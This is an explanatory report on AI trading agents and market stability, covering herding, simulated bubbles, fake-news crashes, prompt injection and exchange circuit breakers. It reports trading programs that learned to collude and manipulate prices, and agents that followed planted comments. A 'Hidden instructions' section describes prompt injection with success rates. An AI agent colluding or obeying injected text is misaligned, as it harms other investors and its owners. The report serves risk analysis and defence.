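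In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models respond the same way to the same situation. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the recent price trend, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between a share's price and its true value.

Anyone has a reason to buy a share that is worth $120 and trading at $100, so it is no surprise when models agree to buy it. The researchers therefore removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained and compared what was left. If two models both bought less than the gap alone would suggest because analysts were pessimistic, that counted as similar behaviour.

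Let *σ*² be the variance of this remaining part for one model, *ρ* the average correlation between models, and *N* the number of models. The variance of their average is:

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

Adding more models shrinks the first term, because their individual quirks cancel out, but not the second, which comes from quirks they share. Ross and colleagues found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of just under 0.5.

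| Number of models | Variance if they were independent | Variance at the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

A hundred models like these provide about as much diversity as two independent ones. Wang and Saxena cite a stronger example from a prediction market, where ten language-model forecasters provided about as much diversity as 1.4 independent ones. By the same formula, the correlation between those forecasters would be about 0.7.

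More capable pairs of models responded more alike in the scenarios, whichever of two general tests Ross and colleagues used to rank capability. It made no clear difference whether the same company had made both models. If this holds more widely, a bank can't count on getting different responses by buying its model from a different supplier.

The finding needs more support, though. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can affect the result a lot. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which lowers their measured correlation even if they share the same biases. The researchers averaged five answers per scenario, which removes only some of this randomness. Similar behaviour may also be sensible rather than a shared error. For example, two good models may both rightly buy less after bad news from analysts.

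### When the shared information is wrong

Ross and colleagues then put copies of one model at a time into a simulated market, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. The agents could see a slightly inaccurate estimate of that value.

The price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. In markets made up entirely of agents, the average gap between price and true value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best, although it was the weakest of the three on the general tests. It placed the largest orders for a given gap, so it closed the gap fastest. Acting alike helped here because the agents acted on good information.

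In another test, every agent received eight comments each round saying that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. Suppose the share is worth $120 and trades at $100. An agent that treats the estimate as 25% too high values the share at $96 and sells, when it should buy.

With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders, whose different mistakes partly cancelled out. Between 42% and 68% of the agents' orders pushed the price towards its true value, depending on the model. When the comments were vague and pointed in different directions, all of them did.

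This is a version of the danger that Danielsson and Uthemann attribute to shared signals, but the experiment doesn't show that people would resist the comments any better, because it compares the agents only with random traders. The comments also told the agents what to do, so the test partly measures obedience. Each condition ran only three times. (A later section looks at attackers who plant false information on purpose.)

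### Can one agent start a bubble?

In the experiments above, each market contained copies of a single language model. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, also mixed models from different companies. They tested 15 models, from small open ones to o3, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, repeating an earlier experiment with people. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so its fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. The actual price depends on the forecasts:

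price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If five forecast 60 and one forecasts 300, the average forecast is 100 and the price rises to about 98. A higher forecast therefore helps to raise the price. Because the agents earn more for accurate forecasts, the other five now have a reason to raise theirs, even if they know the asset is worth only 60.

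When all six agents used the same model, some models kept the price near its fundamental value of 60, and others produced bubbles like those in the human experiment. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods.

Mixed markets were less predictable. With the same set-up, prices could stay near 60 in one run and go through several bubbles in another. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents used models that tended to create them. Advanced models that kept to the fundamental value when trading among their own kind began to follow trends when the other agents did. Gemini 3 Flash seemed to reason about what the others would do next, which raised its earnings but made prices more volatile.

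This is closer to copying than anything Hansen and Lee observed without special prompts, but the agents weren't confused about the asset's value. They adapted because the game rewarded them for predicting what the others would do. A trader who expects a bubble to last another week can profit from the same reasoning. But real investors can bet against a price they think is too high, which the agents couldn't do directly, and this may make real bubbles harder to sustain.

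### Learning to hold back

Programs can also learn to coordinate by trial and error. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn more. According to Hansen and Lee, these programs coordinated their trades and earned more than they would have under competition. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that covers this Wharton School research, adds that the programs didn't need to communicate. They responded repeatedly to one another's trades until they were in effect manipulating the price.

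To see why this can be profitable, suppose two programs know that a share trading at $10 is worth $11. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| What they do | Final price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back and buy 25,000 shares | $10.50 | $12,500 |
| One buys 37,500, the other 25,000 | $10.63 | $14,060 and $9,380 |
| Both compete and buy about 33,300 | $10.67 | $11,110 |

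A program that competes instead of holding back gains about $1,560 in that round. If its rival then competes in every later round, the program earns about $1,390 less in each of them than if both had kept holding back, so it is worse off after two such rounds. Programs that trade with each other often enough could learn this from their results without being programmed to collude. Collusion hurts other investors because it keeps the price further from the share's true value.

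These programs learned by trading, while the language models in the other experiments had already been trained on text. Dou and colleagues' results therefore don't show that two chatbots would collude the first time they traded in the same market. But a firm could train a language model further by rewarding it for trading profits, and then the same incentive might apply.

### Why the experiments disagree

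| Study | Comparison group | What agents could use | Models in each market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Finance professionals | Different private signals and past trades | One |
| Ross and colleagues, market tests | Random traders | An estimate of the true value and shared comments | One |
| Saxena and colleagues | People in an earlier experiment | Past prices and the asset's dividend and interest rate | One or several |

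Hansen and Lee's agents look independent because they received different information in the game. Ross and colleagues' agents received the same comments, so nothing prompted them to disagree. In Saxena and colleagues' game, an agent that ignored the others' expectations could forecast badly and earn nothing. The same model could plausibly behave well in the first game, badly in the second and unpredictably in the third.

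The models were also very sensitive to specific instructions. They began copying when Hansen and Lee's prompt specified when to copy, and they mispriced the share when the comments included an instruction to use a lower value. Wang and Saxena cite another simulation in which shared prompts concentrated the agents' trades. Firms that use different models could therefore still act alike if they buy the same research service or build their agents from the same popular template.

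### Would a mix of models help?

People can't take in everything, so each considers only some of the available information and interprets it differently. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England committee that looks for threats to the British financial system, argued that more capable AI could reduce this natural diversity. In his remarks, which appear in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, he said markets would need a mix of trading models to offset the risk. A regulator might likewise want firms to use a variety of models, so that they don't all sell together.

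The experiments support Hall's diagnosis better than the remedy. Ross and colleagues found that capable models resembled each other even when different companies made them. Saxena and colleagues did find differences between models, but these differences sometimes produced bubbles instead of cancelling out. A mix of agents seems more likely to help if they have different information and goals, for example if some manage pensions over decades and others trade within the day.

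The number of models in use is also a poor guide to the orders that reach the market. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) tested several families of language models and found that the way an event was presented could change which of them traded. In one event involving a company's financing, changing the presentation added 68 net sales by Qwen, an Alibaba model. It also added 28 net purchases by Mistral and reduced Llama's net sales by 37, so the market received only three extra net sales overall. If Mistral and Llama had not traded, it would have received all 68, even though three families of models were still in use.

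### What central banks are studying

In Project Logos, the Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out whether AI agents herd. They are also considering what officials could do about it, including circuit breakers and kill switches for use if AI models malfunction, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), a Hong Kong news report on Breeden's June speech. Breeden was concerned that agents responding to similar prompts in the same way could make prices swing more when markets are already under stress.

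Hall's May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, explored how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but named herding as a risk to watch.

Hall returned to the subject on November 11, 2026, in *Principals and Agents*, a speech that the Bank of England lists as given at a workshop on quantitative finance. According to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), Hall argued that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity. Later that month the whole committee warned that autonomous AI could add to volatility and pressure on liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank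 warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee considered both agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across firms.

The simulations offer some support for Hall's first two concerns. They provide very little evidence about liquidity, because the simulated markets never run out of it. Hansen and Lee's software always accepts the next trade, Ross and colleagues' market maker always quotes buy and sell prices half a percent apart, and Saxena and colleagues calculate the price from forecasts. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, many buyers withdrew. An experiment in which AI market makers can also withdraw would better test Hall's concern about liquidity.

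### From simulations to live markets

Few financial firms let AI agents trade freely, so there isn't much live behaviour to study. In a Bank of England and FCA survey of about 100 firms, 80% said they had deployed AI agents but only 2% said they gave them a high degree of autonomy, 凤凰网 reports, citing the Financial Times. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to make trading decisions by itself.

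A person who approves each trade might reduce herding by rejecting some of the agents' ideas. But if staff at many firms read similar recommendations from similar models and accept most of them, their trades could become more alike. None of these experiments tested people who trade on an agent's advice, although that is closer to how professional firms now use AI.

The survey also found that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, and that three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. This dependence is a clear risk if a supplier fails, but it is much weaker evidence of herding, because two firms can rent computers from the same company and give their agents opposite instructions.

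Even when agents do trade, supervisors can't tell from similar orders alone why the agents acted alike. If a hundred agents sell after a bank reports losses, they may have copied one another or had the same good reason to sell. Hansen and Lee point out that researchers already struggle to separate the two when people trade. To separate them for agents, supervisors would need to know which orders came from agents, which models those agents used and what information they had. Supervisors could then compare agents with people who had the same information at the same time, including on days when prices were falling sharply.

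## Can a false signal set off the automated response?

On April 23, 2013, at 13:07:50 New York time, the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account posted "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The story was false, and hackers had taken over the account. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) reports that a fund tracking the S&P 500 fell by 0.95% on the Toronto Stock Exchange in just over two minutes. An AP journalist tweeted at 13:10:02 that the agency had been hacked, and the price recovered about as quickly as it had fallen. Reuters estimated that the drop briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, KQED reported.

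The hackers moved prices without accessing anyone's trading system. AI trading agents could make such attacks more damaging, because many of them may read the same false story and sell at once. In a simulated market for a thinly traded share, a few hundred agents were enough to cause a crash, but adding simple rules outside the language model prevented it. A false signal can also make a bank's security software lock out the bank's own staff or customers.

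### Who sold first?

Many people blamed the 2013 fall on programs that read the news. Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* relays a Wall Street Journal account in which such programs treated the tweet as true. Such programs did exist by then. News companies were already selling articles in a form that trading programs could score as good or bad, and one supplier had let its clients' programs use tweets since 2009.

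The timing suggests that people sold first. Eric Hunsader of the data company Nanex told Fortune (2013) that high-frequency traders didn't react until 15 seconds after the tweet, although most programs respond within milliseconds. He thought people made the first trades and programs joined in once prices were falling. Wang and Saxena blame automated systems that traded on an unchecked headline, but that goes further than this evidence allows. According to a summary of a later study by the University at Buffalo (2015), nobody knows for sure what caused the crash.

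There is better evidence that fast traders withdrew. On the day of the tweet, a trader complained to Carrier Management (2013) that high-frequency firms cancel their orders over "one little tweet". Baldauf and Mollner compared how faster and slower firms on the Toronto exchange traded through their standing offers to buy and sell. In the first seconds after the tweet, the faster firms made relatively few of these trades, which fits with their having cancelled outdated offers. Slower firms were left to trade at the old prices. Over the next two minutes, the faster firms made relatively more of these trades, at the new prices.

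These data can't show whether any program read the tweet, because they record times only to the second and not the reasons for trades. Baldauf and Mollner also valued each trade at the price just before the hoax came to light, so their figures don't show who had made money by the end of the day.

Market reactions to the American president's tweets offer clearer evidence that programs trade on social media. Scharnowski (2026), in *Social media high-frequency trading and market making after-hours*, found that price swings grew and liquidity worsened within fractions of a second of such a tweet, faster than a person could read it. The effect was stronger outside the main trading hours, when liquidity is already lower.

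### One headline, three models

The news-reading programs of 2013 mostly scored words. Wang and Saxena tested how language models respond to a false report, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares and had to answer with one order stating whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares.

The models made this decision in 108 situations, three times each. The situations combined three large American companies, nine recent price changes from −6% to +6%, and a position that was either new or already down 3%. In half of the situations, the models also read an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

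With the report, Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of them. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Reports of a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation had much the same effect, with DeepSeek selling in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. This was also true when the prompt imitated a team with analysts and a cautious risk manager.

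Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets.

| Hoax | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of its 324 decisions about the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of those it wrote that the news needed confirmation. It could therefore be cautious about news, but it was not cautious at all about the Emulex press release.

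The table shows Gemini's result for a version of the AP tweet that replaced Obama's name with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax. It had apparently memorised the event, which wouldn't help it recognise a new hoax. Testing a model on famous old hoaxes can therefore make it look safer than it is.

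The test has no human comparison, so it doesn't show that people would have been calmer. If Hunsader is right, people were the first to sell in 2013. The models also had no way to look anything up before answering. An agent that could search other news sources might have found that nobody else was reporting the story, but it would have reacted more slowly.

### From one seller to a crash

One agent selling 300 shares hardly affects a market. To find out what many agents would do together, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share and ran it for an hour at a time. Selling lowers the price, and the same sale lowers it up to five times as much when prices have been swinging. Value traders, who know what the stock is worth, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

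The price therefore falls until the value traders buy as fast as the others sell, which gives a rough rule:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, the time TradingAgents needs. The agents decide at different moments within those four minutes, and they buy or sell as often as the real models did in the same situation. A fake headline reaches about 93% of them.

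| Seller | Shares sold | Time taken | Fall by the rough rule | Average fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small selling program | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Large selling program | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | About 112,000 | 4 minutes | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The agents sell fewer shares than the small program but do far more damage, mainly because they sell faster. The rough rule still underestimates the fall because each agent sells its whole holding in one order. This makes the price more volatile, and in this market volatility reduces liquidity.

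Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a crash. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by only 0.1%. When 100 DeepSeek agents were trading, it caused a crash in only 2% of runs, but the share rose to 30% for 150 agents and 92% for 200. With 300 or more agents, the headline caused a crash in every run, whichever of the three models the agents used.

The price then recovered within minutes, as it did in 2013. But the agents' owners had sold at low prices, and with 400 agents they ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares. Someone who had bet on a fall before posting the headline would have made money at their expense.

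### A crash without an attacker

Some models also sell because the price is falling, even without news. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the share had dropped 6% in five minutes and the position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in such cases too, but it often bought when its position was new. Luna never traded without a headline.

The *g* in the cascade formula measures this feedback. Wang and Saxena put 400 DeepSeek agents in the market and let the large selling program push the price down by 9.2%, about as far as in the 2010 Flash Crash. The last column gives the *g* that would produce each result under that formula.

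| Agents in the market | Total fall | Implied *g* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 0 |
| 400, deciding every 240 seconds | 17.3% | 0.47 |
| 400, deciding every 120 seconds | 24.6% | 0.63 |
| 400, deciding every 60 seconds | 35.9% | 0.74 |

Making the agents four times as fast roughly doubled the fall, because faster agents sell before the value traders have had time to buy. A slow agent can harm its owner in a falling market, but the outcome can be worse for everybody when many agents are faster.

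The model made a large difference. Gemini agents deepened the fall to only 10.8%, and Luna agents didn't deepen it at all, although they could start a crash themselves after a headline. The instructions mattered too. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents five different investing styles, one of which was to follow price trends, 400 Luna agents deepened the same fall to 12.7%.

### Which controls worked?

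Wang and Saxena tested four controls. The first is a freeze, a fixed rule that blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. The second is a pair of hard limits: each agent can hold at most 300 shares and must stop trading once it has lost 3%. Neither control uses the language model, so they don't have to wait for its output or rely on its judgement. The third lets agents act on a headline only if a second source confirms it, and the fourth is the trading pause that American exchanges apply to large companies' shares.

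The table gives the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Small selling program | Large selling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Freeze, hard limits and second source | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

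The freeze was the best single control because it worked whatever caused the fall. The hard limits worked almost as well against falling prices, but 6% of the headline runs still crashed because the agents sold on the news before any of them had lost money.

The exchange pause didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The pause compares the price with a five-minute average, and the agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

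The freeze sometimes stopped trading when there was no shock. Over an hour, this happened 0.6 times on average with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. Raising the freeze's threshold cut these figures to 0.2 and 1.5 and still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of what it would have been without agents. Owners might also worry that the freeze would stop them from selling after bad news that is true. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the share's real value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

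### A limit that sells makes things worse

The hard limits stop an agent from trading but leave it with its shares. Many investors instead use stop-loss orders, which sell the shares. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents stop-losses at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their own 3% thresholds, and their sales triggered still more.

The freeze didn't help, because the stop-loss sales bypassed it. With both the freeze and the stop-losses in place, the price collapsed in all 150 runs of the large selling program. Real investors choose different levels for their stop-losses, which should spread out the sales and reduce the damage. But a firm that runs many agents could easily give them all the same level.

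A stop-loss can still be right for one investor when few others in the market have one. It becomes dangerous when many agents hold the same share and react at the same loss. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that an agent that reaches its loss limit stop trading and keep its position. The owner could then lose more if the price keeps falling for a good reason, so somebody has to decide soon what to do with the shares.

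### When is a second source really a second source?

DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the false report in the 2013 AP tweet never appeared on AP's own news wire, which other media use as a source. A program that required confirmation from the wire would therefore not have acted on the tweet.

A check that counts news organisations would have failed on April 7, 2025, when a false headline on social media claimed that US President Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Jones (2025) reported that the claim briefly added an estimated $2.4 trillion to the value of American shares before the White House denied it. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* describes how the headline spread. The television channel CNBC put it on screen by 10:18 a.m., after an employee wrongly believed that colleagues had confirmed it. Reuters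 distributed it two minutes later, citing CNBC. The check would have found two news organisations, although neither had any evidence of its own.

Software also could not have rejected the headline as implausible. PolitiFact notes that two days later Trump announced a 90-day delay for some tariffs on every country except China.

Wang and Saxena simulated this weakness by letting the check fail for some of the agents. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in 88% of runs. When they added the freeze and hard limits, no run crashed. They point out that the four old hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. A program that checked only the source's name would probably have accepted all four. A better check would trace where each outlet got the story, but that takes time, and outlets rarely make clear where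 a copied story began.

Few designs include any of these controls. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found that none describes a freeze independent of the language model, and none both tracks where its news came from and requires a second source. Seven of the designs have public code, and none of those seven enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes that can't send orders by themselves, so a broker that connects one to real accounts could still add its own limits.

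### How many agents would it take in a real market?

The simulated share is much easier to move than a large company's. Selling about $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, the number of agents needed for a near-certain crash grew in proportion. The market five times as deep needed 1,500 agents, about 1% of the agentic accounts that Robinhood has reported. But those agents would each have to hold $30,000 of the same share, read the same headline and trade without their owners' approval, which Robinhood's own agents request by default.

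The result also depends on when the agents make their decisions. In the main experiment every agent decides once in each four-minute period, so all the sales arrive within four minutes. When each agent had its own interval, anywhere from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, while 600 agents crashed it in 97%. Real agents run on many schedules, and some check the market only once a day, which spreads their sales over a much longer period. Software that triggers an agent as soon as news arrives would bring the sales closer together.

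Other changes to the set-up had a similar effect. They raised the number of agents needed for a crash without ruling one out.

| Change | Crashes with 200 DeepSeek agents | Crashes with 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
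| Agents follow five investing styles | 4% | 100% |

Mixing all three models hardly helped because all three usually sold on this headline, and crashes still occurred in 92% of runs with 200 agents. This fits the evidence in the last section that using several companies' models doesn't guarantee different decisions.

The value traders make the simulation calmer and simpler than a real market. They always know that the share is worth $100 and never stop buying below that price, so their buying always pushes the price back toward $100. In a real crash, nobody can be sure what a share is worth, and many buyers leave. But real bargain hunters may buy faster than the simulation's 80 shares a second per dollar.

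For most runs, Wang and Saxena used a table of the models' earlier answers. They checked it by letting Luna decide live for each agent in the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same number as with the table. The mechanism therefore seems sound, but the stock was invented, so the numbers of agents shouldn't be used to predict a crash in a real one.

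### Hidden instructions

A false headline can mislead an agent, but an attacker can also try to give the agent instructions through prompt injection, which means hiding them in data that a language model reads. This can work because the model receives both its owner's instructions and outside data as text, and doesn't reliably tell them apart.

Suppose a bank's security assistant summarises alerts by reading system logs and support tickets, many of which contain text that outsiders can influence. An instruction injected into that text might lead the assistant to describe a real attack as harmless, so that an analyst closes the alert. If the assistant can also act, the instruction might lead it to disconnect a working computer or leave an intruder's account open. Injected text might also lead a trading agent to place an order its owner never wanted.

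The engineers from Exeter Finance and Tyson Foods, whose assistant had read-only access, told their audience to treat logs, tickets and pasted text as untrusted, according to American Banker. They also required the assistant to support each claim with specific evidence. This lets an analyst check the summary against the original records, but it doesn't prevent an injection.

Newer models resist some prompt injection attacks, but not reliably. Wang and Saxena cite a test in which hidden instructions succeeded in 11% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 27% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 30% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. More elaborate attacks succeeded in 63% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro. The tests used general-purpose agents, so a trading agent with tight permissions might do better.

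Even a low rate can matter when agents pass text to one another, as they do in 10 of the 15 published designs. Let *k* be the number of agents that read each message, and *p* the chance that a reader both follows the hidden instruction and passes it on. One compromised agent then compromises on average:

*R* = *kp*

If *R* is above 1, the instruction can keep spreading. At the lowest rate in the test, a *p* of 10.7%, this happens once each message has ten readers. The true *p* is probably lower, because the test counted only whether an agent followed the instruction. The formula also assumes that every agent is equally easy to fool. Still, it suggests that limiting how many agents can read one another's messages is an easy precaution.

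False news may be a bigger danger to trading agents than injected instructions. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested both over about 10,000 decisions on 15 American shares. Injected instructions changed the agent's decision in 14% of cases, and plausible false news changed it in 62%. These figures include any change in the action or the number of shares, even if it wouldn't have cost the owner much. The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

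The difference makes sense because an agent has to abandon its task to follow an injected instruction, whereas reacting to a false report is part of its task if its owner told it to trade on news. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions won't flag the report.

The remedy for both is to keep the important limits outside the model. If separate software rejects any order above $5,000, neither a hidden instruction nor a convincing story can make the agent place a larger one. This works only if the agent can't change that software. In two of the seven released designs, the program runs code written by the model without isolating it from the rest of the computer, so an injection could do much more than cause a bad trade.

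### Lockouts that an attacker wants

Some attacks aim to trigger the automated response. Many services lock an account after several wrong passwords, to stop thieves from guessing. But anybody who can enter wrong passwords for an account may also be able to lock out its owner. This is a denial-of-service attack, which aims to stop people from using a system. The same can happen with any automatic block, freeze or disconnection that an outsider can trigger, even if neither side uses AI.

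Better detection doesn't solve this problem, because the alarm is correct. Someone hostile is trying to get into the account, but the response harms the victim. The threshold formula can also mislead here, because it uses an average cost *C* for a wrong block, while an attacker can choose the account and moment that make the cost highest, such as a trader's account while prices are falling.

A false signal can also take far more effort to undo than to create. Suppose an attacker's program causes a bank to lock 100,000 customers' accounts, a quarter of those customers call, and each call takes five minutes. Answering them takes more than 2,000 hours of staff time, and customers with stolen cards have to wait too.

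The bank can use a narrower response, such as slowing down repeated attempts or asking for a second proof of identity, so that the real customer still gets in. A lock that expires after a short time also saves the customer a phone call, though it gives a thief more chances to guess. Where possible, the bank can block the computers that the attempts come from instead of locking the account, but attackers often use many computers, and some of these may belong to other customers.

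The bank could require a person's approval before the software locks an account that payment systems or security staff depend on, and keep a separate way in for emergencies. Frick's rule that an analyst handles internet addresses the organisation needs is a similar safeguard, because a false warning then can't make the software cut the bank off from, say, its card network. A cap on automatic actions, such as the 20 laptops an hour suggested earlier, also limits the damage from a provoked response. But once the software reaches the cap, it stops responding to real intrusions as well, so someone has to be ready to take over.

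The freeze that worked well in the simulated market has the same weakness. A trader with enough money to push a thinly traded share down sharply could trigger it and keep the agents out of the market for ten minutes. The agents' owners would still have their shares, which is better than selling at the bottom, but any who urgently needed to sell would have to do it by hand.

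## Which automatic brakes work, and what do the rules require?

The automatic brakes with the best record are checks that reject a bad order before it reaches the exchange. They blocked more than half of Citigroup's $444 billion mistake before any selling began. They can't help when thousands of ordinary orders from different firms push prices down together. Exchanges respond to those falls by pausing trading, with mixed results. The American market-wide halts of March 2020 went smoothly, while China dropped its version after four trading days.

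American and European rules already require brokers to check orders, whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model produced them. The rules place few duties on a retail customer's AI agent. The main 2026 proposals on such agents are voluntary guidance, an idea for research and a list of questions.

### From one order to the whole market

Suppose a program should sell 1,000 shares at about $40 each, but a fault makes it try to sell 100,000, worth $4 million. If it sends a single order, a check that rejects any order above $1 million blocks it. If it sends 100 orders of $40,000 each, they all pass that check, but a $1 million limit on the program's total stops it after 25 orders.

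Suppose 100 customers of different brokers each run a program that sells 1,000 shares at the same moment. Every order is small, and no broker has an unusual total. Only the exchange can act, and because it reacts to the price, it acts after the price has already fallen.

| Brake | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Price check | How far an order's price is from the market price | A slow fall, in which every order is close to the last price |
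| Size check | The value or number of shares in one order | A large trade split into small orders |
| Total limit | All the orders or positions of one customer or firm | The same trade at many firms |
| Loss limit | How much a position has lost so far | Mistakes that haven't lost money yet |
| Kill switch | Nothing by itself, so a person or another limit has to trigger it | Trades that have already happened |
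| Pause in one share | A fast price move in that share | A slow fall |
| Market-wide halt | The fall in a share index since the previous close | A crash in a few shares |

Loss limits trigger late. A program that buys $50 million of unwanted shares at the market price loses almost nothing at first. If the price then drops 2% while the firm sells them, the firm loses $1 million. A position limit would have stopped the program before it bought most of the shares.

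After someone uses a kill switch, the firm still holds the shares the system bought and has to decide what to do with them. European exchanges must be able to cancel a firm's orders at its request, which helps if the firm's own computers have stopped responding.

### A pause in one share

In the Flash Crash, some American shares traded at one cent. Exchanges responded by introducing trading pauses for individual shares. In 2013 they began replacing the first version of these pauses with a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a band around each share's recent price and forbids trades outside it.

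For most of the day, the band for large companies' shares priced above $3 extends 5% on either side of a reference price. For most other shares above $3, it extends 10%. The reference price is the average trade price over the previous five minutes, and it changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%.

Suppose a large company's shares have a reference price of $40 and can trade between $38 and $42. Bad news arrives, sellers offer shares at $38, and nobody will pay that much. Unless all those offers are bought or cancelled within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the shares declares a five-minute pause in their trading on every American exchange. Trading resumes with an auction. If the auction price is $37, the new band runs from $35.15 to $38.85.

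The band works better than a rule that only reacts to bad trades, because it prevents the one-cent trade. But a steady fall may not trigger a pause. If a share drops by 1% a minute, the five-minute average stays only about 2.5% above the latest price. Even with the delay in updating the reference price, the share remains inside its band, and after 20 minutes it has fallen 18% without a pause. The pause failed to start in Wang and Saxena's simulated hoaxes for the same reason.

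### 1,278 pauses in a day

The rule was tested hardest on August 24, 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a fall in Chinese markets. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, an average of almost three each.

Most of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, traders buy the fund and sell the shares, which brings the two prices back together. This trade is risky when trading in the fund might stop, or when some of the shares in the basket haven't started trading that day. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by 26%, although the index never fell much more than 5%.

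Pausing one security can therefore remove buyers from another. The pauses also didn't limit how far a fund could fall in a day, because the exchange set a new price band after each auction. A fund could fall in several steps, with a pause between them.

Exchanges have since changed the auctions. If the auction price would be too far from the earlier price, the pause continues for another five minutes and the permitted range widens, which gives buyers more time to arrive. Exchanges also dropped the double-width bands that applied just after the opening. These changes address what went wrong in 2015, but nobody can know how prices would have moved that morning without the pauses. Prices might have fallen further, as some did in 2010.

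### Halting everything

American exchanges also halt all share trading if the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Each level can trigger only one halt a day. Trading in related futures in Chicago stops too.

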